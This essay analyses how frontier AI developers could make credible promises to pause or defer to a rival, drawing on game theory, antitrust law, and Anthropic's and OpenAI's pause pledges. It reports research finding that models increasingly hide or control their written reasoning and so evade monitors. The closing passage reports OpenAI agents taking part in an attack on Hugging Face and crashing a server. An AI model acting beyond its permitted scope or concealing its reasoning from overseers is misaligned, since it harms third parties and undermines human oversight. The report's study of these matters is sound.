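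Developers can avoid some of the danger by making commitments before they know who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model with a pledge to donate part of the winner's profits to good causes. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, b is 0.5, both teams pledge half the prize, and each values donated money at 80 percent of money it keeps. The follower then has less reason to overtake, so the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues find that firms that pledge early rarely want to withdraw when they learn each other's capabilities.

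### Who is ahead in late 2026

AI developers know a lot about each other's released models, but the lead can change within weeks. On 28 October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Three weeks later it ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A rule that whoever is behind must stop would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to stop in October and Google to stop in November. A company that expects to regain the lead with its next release has little reason to accept such a rule.

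Which model leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but considered it bad at software engineering. Two companies could therefore each cite a respectable test to show that the other should defer.

The gap to the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is easier to see. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models take to match earlier scores by the best closed ones. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Mozilla and Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. These gaps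 limit how much time a frontier company could give the leader by deferring to it before somebody else caught up.

Governments can know the size of a lead without knowing whether it is large enough to let them slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people who fear losing the race seize on any evidence that China is catching up, including evidence that has little to do with frontier AI. For them, a bigger measured lead may not make stopping easier.

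Released models also show only part of what a company has. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of OpenAI's internal data, even though the data shows competitors where the company stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Pachocki hopes companies can use it to agree on limits. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that differences in data and in how models split up text make companies hard to compare.

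Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with similar data for Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 score almost the same on this measure (0.904 and 0.902) but 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both but scored only 137 on the index. A limit based on prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

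Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A rival that relied on those estimates would have overestimated the computing power it needed to catch up. Correcting those estimates makes the race easier to understand, but may encourage a follower that had thought it was too far behind.

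### How dangerous the projects are

Companies reveal much less about risk than about capability, and their disclosures about risk mostly concern their safety efforts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published in September. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90 percent. Automated monitors blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by Anthropic's research and engineering agents. In one week in July, 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work.

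These figures could help a rival see whether Anthropic was cutting its safety work. They don't show how likely Anthropic's project is to end in catastrophe, and a low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior. A follower most needs to know what Anthropic would do with an extra three months if a competitor stopped, and the figures don't show that either.

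Outside assessors can see more. From August to October 2026, METR had deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before, and information about a rival goes out of date sooner.

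METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. A company can't always share evidence about risk without also sharing evidence about capability. An assessor that sees everything and publishes only its conclusions avoids part of this problem if rivals trust its judgement.

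Even a developer that wants to be honest may not know its own risk level. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI, a research body within the UK government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting less reliable. It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

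It is also hard to tell from outside whether a rival has stopped. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's leaders warned the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. They added that outsiders often can't check whether a company is following its own safety rules. A company that has released nothing for several months may therefore have stopped, or it may be using a better model to build the next one.

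## What makes a promise to stop believable

An inspector with full access can confirm that a developer has stopped for now. Before the leader slows down, it also needs to know that the follower won't start again next month, when a slower leader would be easier to overtake.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how people make such assurances believable. His paper *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the $20,000 he would pay, so $16,000 has become his limit, and the seller can check this.

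A promise becomes believable when the person who makes it can no longer break it or would lose too much by doing so. Schelling points out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

The other side also has to see the commitment and understand it. Its terms have to refer to something observable, even if that isn't what the parties care about, which is why employers often pay salespeople for sales instead of effort. A promise to train no model with more than a stated amount of computation leaves much less to argue about than a promise not to develop dangerous AI. Finally, anyone who can release the promiser must have no reason to do so. In the house example, the seller could tell the third person that the bet will pay nothing if the sale falls through, and offer them $100 to cancel the bet.

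### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

Developers usually make promises about stopping long before they have to keep them. OpenAI, for example, was still a nonprofit research lab in 2018 when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. Suppose keeping such a promise would cost a developer $100 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the promise will ever apply. The expected cost of making the promise is $1 billion, but if the promise does come to apply, keeping it will cost the full $100 billion.

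The follower is most tempted to restart after the leader has slowed down. Suppose the follower values the leader's safe success at 0.5 and the leader will now finish with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Staying out is then worth 0.45 to the follower. If it restarts, it has a 70 percent chance of overtaking the leader and finishing with a 20 percent risk, which makes restarting worth about 0.70. To keep the follower out, a penalty must be at least as large as the difference of 0.25, which is about half of what the follower gains by winning instead of losing.

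If winning instead of losing is worth $10 billion, a $5 billion penalty for breaking the promise is enough. If the technology turns out to be worth $1 trillion to the winner, the penalty would have to be about $490 billion. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem, in which sums that look enormous today may look trivial to whoever has powerful AI. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they are close to winning.

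Both problems are reasons to make binding commitments early, while developers still think they would give up little by making them. They are also reasons to use penalties that grow with the prize. A follower that pledges a quarter of its shares has more to lose as the technology becomes more valuable, whereas a fixed fine becomes less of a deterrent.

### What a follower can give up

The most convincing thing a follower can do is probably to sell its computing power. This is also very expensive, because an AI company uses many of the same chips to serve its customers. The follower could later rent or buy more, but this would take time and be hard to hide on a large scale. If rebuilding took nine months and the leader needed only six to finish safely, the sale would be commitment enough. The choice of buyer also matters, because the leader might use the extra chips to go faster, and a third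 developer could use them to become a new close rival to the leader.

Patell and Guest suggest a less drastic version for governments. A country could place chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the country broke its promise. A company could do the same and continue to serve its customers, but the host would need to be able to tell whether the company was running existing models or training a new one.

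Handing over a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is much less convincing. The follower can keep a copy, and nobody can easily prove that every copy is gone. The handover also gives the leader whatever progress the follower had made, which may speed up the leader's development.

Researchers are harder to replace than weights, and they could help the leader with safety work. OpenAI's charter suggests something like this when it promises to "start assisting" a rival. But a company can't transfer its employees as it can its chips. Some would refuse to join the leader, and might join a third developer or start a new one. California law also voids most agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor, so the follower could hire back many of those who did join the leader.

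A contract can impose a penalty on the follower for restarting, and the leader is a better recipient than a charity. The follower could offer a charity a small part of the penalty to cancel the contract, and the charity would be tempted to accept because it gets nothing if the follower keeps its word. In the example above, restarting would raise the follower's payoff by about 0.25. If the leader also values its rival's safe success at 0.5, the leader's payoff would fall by 0.35, from 0.90 to 0.55. The follower therefore couldn't profitably pay the leader enough to cancel the contract.

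Such a contract still fails if the follower can't pay. Schelling gives the example of a contractor with no assets to pay damages. An AI company that has spent its investors' money on computing could go bankrupt, so the leader would want a third party to hold the penalty money before the leader slowed down. A contract in which one competitor pays another to stay out of a market also raises serious problems under competition law.

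A follower could also give somebody else the power to decide. In Schelling's essay, a buyer can hold out for a low price if his board has authorised him to pay no more and can't meet again for several months. A follower could give an outside board control of its computing budget, with instructions not to fund new training until the leader finishes. The board would need members who gain nothing from a restart and whom the company can't dismiss. Investors would probably dislike this, and they often have the power to change a company's rules. They would find it harder to replace a public official, such as one of the two state attorneys general who negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring.

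Reputation requires no setup, but it works only if people can see both the promise and whether the company keeps it, and if the company has something to lose later. Schelling suggests building trust by dividing a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, either may refuse to pay once the other has paid. If they alternate small payments, neither ever risks more than one small payment.

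A follower could likewise switch off a tenth of its chips each month, as long as outside evaluators reported that the leader was slowing down as agreed. That way it would not give up everything for nothing. But the final step of finishing the technology can't be split into small exchanges, and whoever finishes first may no longer need anyone's trust.

The strongest commitments leave the follower unable to restart, so it can do nothing if the leader turns out to be reckless or a third developer overtakes the leader. The follower could write exceptions for these cases into its promise, but then the leader has to worry that the follower will find an excuse to use them.

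### What the leader has to promise

Once the follower has permanently stopped, it has little power over the leader. It needs assurance that the leader will slow down enough to make the technology safer and will use its success in a way the follower can accept.

A leader has its own reasons to keep a promise to slow down if it understands the danger and has no other rival close behind. Once it has won, though, it may gain a great deal by breaking a promise about what it will do with the technology.

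But this promise doesn't have to be completely reliable. In the earlier race, where stopping cuts the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent, a follower that values the leader's victory at only 0.2 gets 0.26 by racing and 0.18 by stopping. If the leader promises limits on its power that would raise that value to 0.5, the follower should stop if it thinks the leader is at least 30 percent likely to keep its word.

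### Telling a restrained leader from an aggressive one

Patell and Guest studied how a country leading the race could make such a promise believable. They suppose that the United States is about to gain an AI-based advantage so large that it could threaten the survival of other states. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to show that it wouldn't use its advantage to threaten other states' survival.

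They model this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from what the first player does. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses a costly signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive state gains from exploiting it. B most prefers peace, then fighting early, then being exploited.

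Suppose each side loses 3 in a war, an aggressive state gains 10 from exploiting the advantage, and peace is worth 0. A restrained state might try to prove its restraint by giving up 5 in advance, for example by destroying valuable equipment. But if this convinced B not to attack, an aggressive state would do it too, because it would end up with 10 − 5 = 5 instead of −3. The sacrifice would have to exceed 13 to deter an aggressive state, and a restrained state would rather go to war than give up that much.

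The aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding the war, so a signal can help only if the burden it places on A depends on what A does with its advantage.

| Signal | When A bears the cost | Can it stop an aggressive state from exploiting its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, such as destroying equipment | Now, whatever A does later | No |
| Instalment cost, such as maintaining a base abroad | Later, whatever A does | No |
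| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Only if A exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |
| Reducible cost, such as assets in escrow | Now, but A recovers it by showing restraint | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |

If A would lose 10 or more by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive state has no reason to do so. Both types then send the signal and show restraint, so B never learns which type it faces but doesn't need to know.

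Tied hands and reducible costs can also reveal A's type, but only in the unusual case where an aggressive state prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused, for example because it fears that B will catch up. Such a state might value an unused advantage at −4 and war at −3. It then won't imitate a restrained state if exploiting the advantage after sending the signal carries a penalty of at least 13. Sunk and instalment costs don't separate the two types even in this case.

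A follower deciding whether to stop also has to judge whether it can trust the leader. A leading AI company that wants its rival to drop out might publish safety research or spend heavily on testing. This can show that the company is able to build the technology more safely, but it is little evidence of how the company would use its victory, since an unscrupulous leader would gain at least as much from the rival's departure. The follower would learn more from what the leader would lose by breaking its word.

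The hardest part is making the forfeit large enough. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs promising, but see three difficulties with placing assets in escrow. If the leader gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can break its promise after that. Nobody knows how much would be enough, since powerful AI could make the leader far richer. The leader might also use its new power to take the assets back by force, although the holder might destroy them first.

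Another difficulty is the type shift problem, in which a restrained state later turns aggressive. In the model, if B would lose 30 by being exploited, it attacks when it sees more than a 10 percent chance that this will happen. Patell and Guest conclude that this can break an arrangement based on tied hands. However, in their own model, a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter a restrained one that became aggressive later. Changing intentions therefore matter only if the penalty is too small or if new leaders value dominance more than anyone had expected.

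A rival's uncertainty makes it easier to reassure. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A will ever gain a decisive advantage, and a 70 percent chance that A would then exploit it. The overall chance is 14 percent, which in this example is high enough for B to attack. If modest measures reduced the 70 percent to 45, the overall chance would fall to 9 percent and B would hold back. Patell and Guest suggest combining several such measures, including more oversight by Congress and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty.

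Another option is to make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that can't or won't help with it. This would be the most convincing assurance if it worked, but developers can't yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. A system that refused to design weapons might still do research that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse.

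### Sharing the prize

The windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of its profits, makes defeat less costly. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the loser's payoff from a rival's safe success is

(1 − τ)b + τd

where τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away and d is the value the loser places on the donations, with its own safe success without a clause worth 1. The pledge makes the rival's victory better for the loser whenever d is greater than b.

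Bova and colleagues give an example with two firms and b = 0.5, in which each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Both firms gain by pledging the whole prize before they know who is ahead if d is at least about 0.6. The pledge then raises the value of the rival's safe success to the loser from 0.5 to at least about 0.6. Because the winner gives everything away, a firm's own success is worth no more to it than its rival's, so neither firm has a reason to cut safety in order to win.

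No firm wants to be the only one that signs, so Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined. Firms that sign early rarely want to leave during the race. The temptation to break the commitment is strongest after the race ends, when the winner has already benefited from a safer contest and would gain by keeping the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. A pledge of profits also does little to reassure a follower that mainly fears the leader's political or military power.

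### Voluntary promises with penalties

Mutual promises are easier to study than deferral because each side can punish the other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and advances at speed 1.5 in the main example, but if it wins, it may lose everything in a disaster.

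Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. Above that, both would do better if both were safe. But unsafe behaviour still spreads until the risk reaches 78 percent, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers therefore need something to keep them both safe in how they develop.

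Han and colleagues then let each pair agree in advance to develop safely. The agreement binds them only if both accept. A developer can follow any of five strategies:

- accept and keep the agreement, but never punish a partner who breaks it
- accept, keep the agreement and punish a partner who breaks it
- accept and then develop unsafely anyway
- refuse and develop unsafely
- refuse but develop safely

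Developers who accept and keep the agreement develop unsafely if their partner refuses to sign. Punishing a developer who breaks the agreement slows both the offender and the punisher. In one version, the offender's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the offender falls behind. In another, both lose a full point, so the punisher stops while the offender keeps moving, and some offenders survive. Han and colleagues also test an outside institution that punishes offenders without slowing their partners.

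Agreements with penalties do better than having no rules when the risk is in the middle range. They can also do better than letting developers punish all unsafe behaviour, especially when punishment is expensive. Careful developers stop being careful when they face one that refuses to sign, so it can't exploit them. When the risk is below 33 percent, punishing all unsafe behaviour can force developers to be safe even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Voluntary agreements avoid this because developers can openly refuse them. When the risk is very high, developers choose safety under either system.

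The model is a good argument for punishing broken promises, but a weaker one for leaving safety voluntary. In the model, a disaster's only effect is that the reckless developer loses its winnings. If a disaster would kill bystanders, a 30 percent risk is far too high to justify finishing a third sooner, even if every developer would accept it. The agreements are also conditional commitments, but a follower that has deferred can't respond to a broken promise by developing unsafely itself.

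### Enforcement from outside

Some people conclude that only a government can make such promises reliable. California took a step in this direction with SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

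A developer could use this law to bind itself without an agreement with any rival. If it wrote into its framework that it would stop under certain conditions, the state could sue it for carrying on. But the law is better at exposing a broken promise than at preventing one. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case, as set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they update the published version within 30 days of a material change.

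Outside auditors could make breaches easier to find. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei compared the embedded evaluators in his plan to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. However, bank supervisors have legal powers, while a company that admits evaluators voluntarily may be able to send them away.

Auditors would find it easier to check that a follower had stopped than that a leader would behave well. They mainly have to establish that the follower isn't training large models. Visiting its known data centres wouldn't be enough, because it could be using others in secret. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Chips with built-in limits on their use could help, but the technology may take several years to develop.

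### Competition law

Competition law makes some of these promises risky to make. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to limit output or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could put an agreement to slow AI development in the first category, where a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they researched safety together but set their own timetables.

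On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down together and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. This conflicts with Schelling's advice, because the public declarations that make a promise believable can also be used as evidence of a cartel.

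The plaintiffs want the court to prohibit companies from jointly limiting development speed, computing power and release dates. According to the news site Arab48, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI. On that point the plaintiffs agree with many supporters of a slowdown, who also want governments to set the rules.

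Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported resistance in Washington from people who feared the waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety and invited AI companies to bring him their concerns.

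The department was considering new guidance that autumn. The government had withdrawn its previous guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the newsletter aicentral noted in *The “Safety” Cartel* that officials had not yet replaced them. New guidance would help companies that want to share information about vulnerabilities or test models together, but it wouldn't necessarily cover a joint slowdown, and it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

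Deferral has one advantage over a mutual slowdown under these rules, because a company can decide to stop without asking a rival to do anything. But the follower loses this advantage if it binds itself through a contract with the leader. An agreement in which one competitor stays out of a market for another's benefit is close to what the Sherman Act prohibits, and courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract. A follower would face less legal risk if it made its commitment to a government or an independent trust. It would also need to avoid negotiating its decision with the leader, which makes it harder to get anything in return.

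An American exemption would also not bind developers in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily*, which objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". If an American company deferred to a Chinese one, or the reverse, neither could count on the other country's courts to enforce the agreement against a national champion. The two governments would have to rely on inspections, assets held in a third country, or a stop so expensive to reverse that no court would be needed.

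## What AI companies have promised about stopping, and what they did

AI companies' promises about stopping are passages in documents that the companies wrote and in most cases can rewrite. The companies have not surrendered chips or put assets in escrow to back them. A rival has more reason to believe such a promise if it has a clear trigger, someone outside the company judges when it applies, breaking it would hurt the company, and the rival can see whether the company is keeping it.

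### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

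This is a form of deferral. The early trigger is sensible because a leader can do much more safety work in two years than in two months.

However, OpenAI didn't specify who would decide whether a project was value-aligned, what assisting it would involve, or whether OpenAI could resume competing if the project became reckless. The word "success" is also ambiguous. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of three evenly matched companies will build AGI within two years. Each has a 30 percent chance of being first, so none of them meets the trigger if success means winning the race, but all three might if it means building AGI at all.

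OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that expects to stay there will rarely conclude that a rival is about to beat it.

OpenAI has kept competing with the other leading developers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it was preparing to keep it. The campaign probably would not have asked this if OpenAI had already acted on the promise.

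It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) in Euronews. OpenAI instead expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is closer to a joint slowdown than to deferral.

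But OpenAI didn't withdraw the charter, and its website still carried the clause in August. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. According to Not For Private Gain, the resulting agreements require OpenAI's new for-profit corporation to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. The promise therefore still formally applies, and a public official could ask why OpenAI had ignored it. The trigger is so vague, though, that OpenAI could nearly always answer that no rival was close enough or careful enough.

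### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions, whether or not a rival was ahead. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

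The pledge always had an exception for rivals' conduct. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces that exception through the pledge's different versions. Both write for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Version | Promise about stopping | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards can't keep up | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
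| October 2024 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay development only in certain situations | The promise itself depends on what rivals are doing |

The 2024 exception was much broader than the original, because a single careless competitor near the frontier could release Anthropic from its pledge. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the pledge was already conditional in principle, but that the 2026 version changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind.

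The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. The old policy required evidence that a rival was careless before Anthropic could continue without the promised safeguards. The new one allows it to continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic's main reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. Anthropic (2026) also reported that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a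 RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it argued that this would defeat the purpose of the levels. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious weakness in any promise when whoever makes it also decides whether its conditions have been met, and the new policy has it too.

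### What Anthropic promises now

The current promises are in an appendix on competitors to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
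| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

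A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which comes close to this definition. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic decides whether the broader threshold has been reached.

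Anthropic's promise to be careful when ahead is what a follower considering deferral would want from the leader. It complements OpenAI's charter, though neither company presents its promise as a response to the other's. If OpenAI stepped aside for Anthropic and nobody else was close, Anthropic's policy would require Anthropic to delay development until it could make a strong case for safety.

But Anthropic usually has a close competitor. It doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so it's unclear whether the promise would still apply if a competitor were three months behind. A single careless competitor also rules out the second situation, so neither promise to delay would apply if Anthropic and two careful rivals were level with a reckless fourth company.

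Anthropic also decides for itself whether one of the situations applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will use its best judgement. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on other developers creating similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Outside experts must review some of Anthropic's risk reports and can publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a project.

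Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It had published nine versions by July 2026, less than three years after the first. Most of the changes were minor, but a rival deciding whether to dismantle its own project would have to consider how the policy might change next.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic free to be more careful than it promised, but doesn't give rivals a commitment they can rely on.

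### The charge of a broken promise

Critics had complained about how Anthropic kept its safety commitments before its pledge to pause disappeared. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined the capabilities that would require fourth-level safeguards. But it had not specified the tests that would give early warning of those capabilities, which it had also promised to do.

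The February 2026 rewrite drew much more criticism. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. Zvi credits the company for admitting the change in advance, but expects the change to make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the exception for careless rivals had always existed. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise for show. But they acknowledge that Anthropic had given the impression that the pledge was binding and hadn't corrected that impression.

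The exception weakens the charge if the promise is read literally, but it does little for Anthropic's credibility. A company that lets others believe it has made a stronger promise than it has gets some of the benefit of that promise without being bound by it. When it later relies on the exception, people have reason to look for similar exceptions in its other promises.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed the change because Anthropic would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A commitment is likewise meant to prevent someone from giving in to a temptation they foresee. But Anthropic's policy never bound the company very tightly, since Anthropic could change it on its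 own.

Breaking the promise doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money. Desmarais reported that the company was valued at $800 billion in April, two months after the rewrite. It went public in November and was soon worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors clearly didn't require the pledge, though a damaged reputation may still have hurt the company's recruitment or influence.

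### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a more specific promise than the charter. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model once it judges that the model has reached a "critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research. That condition was met in August 2026.

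About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests that the agents were running. On 27 June, its staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face reported it publicly.

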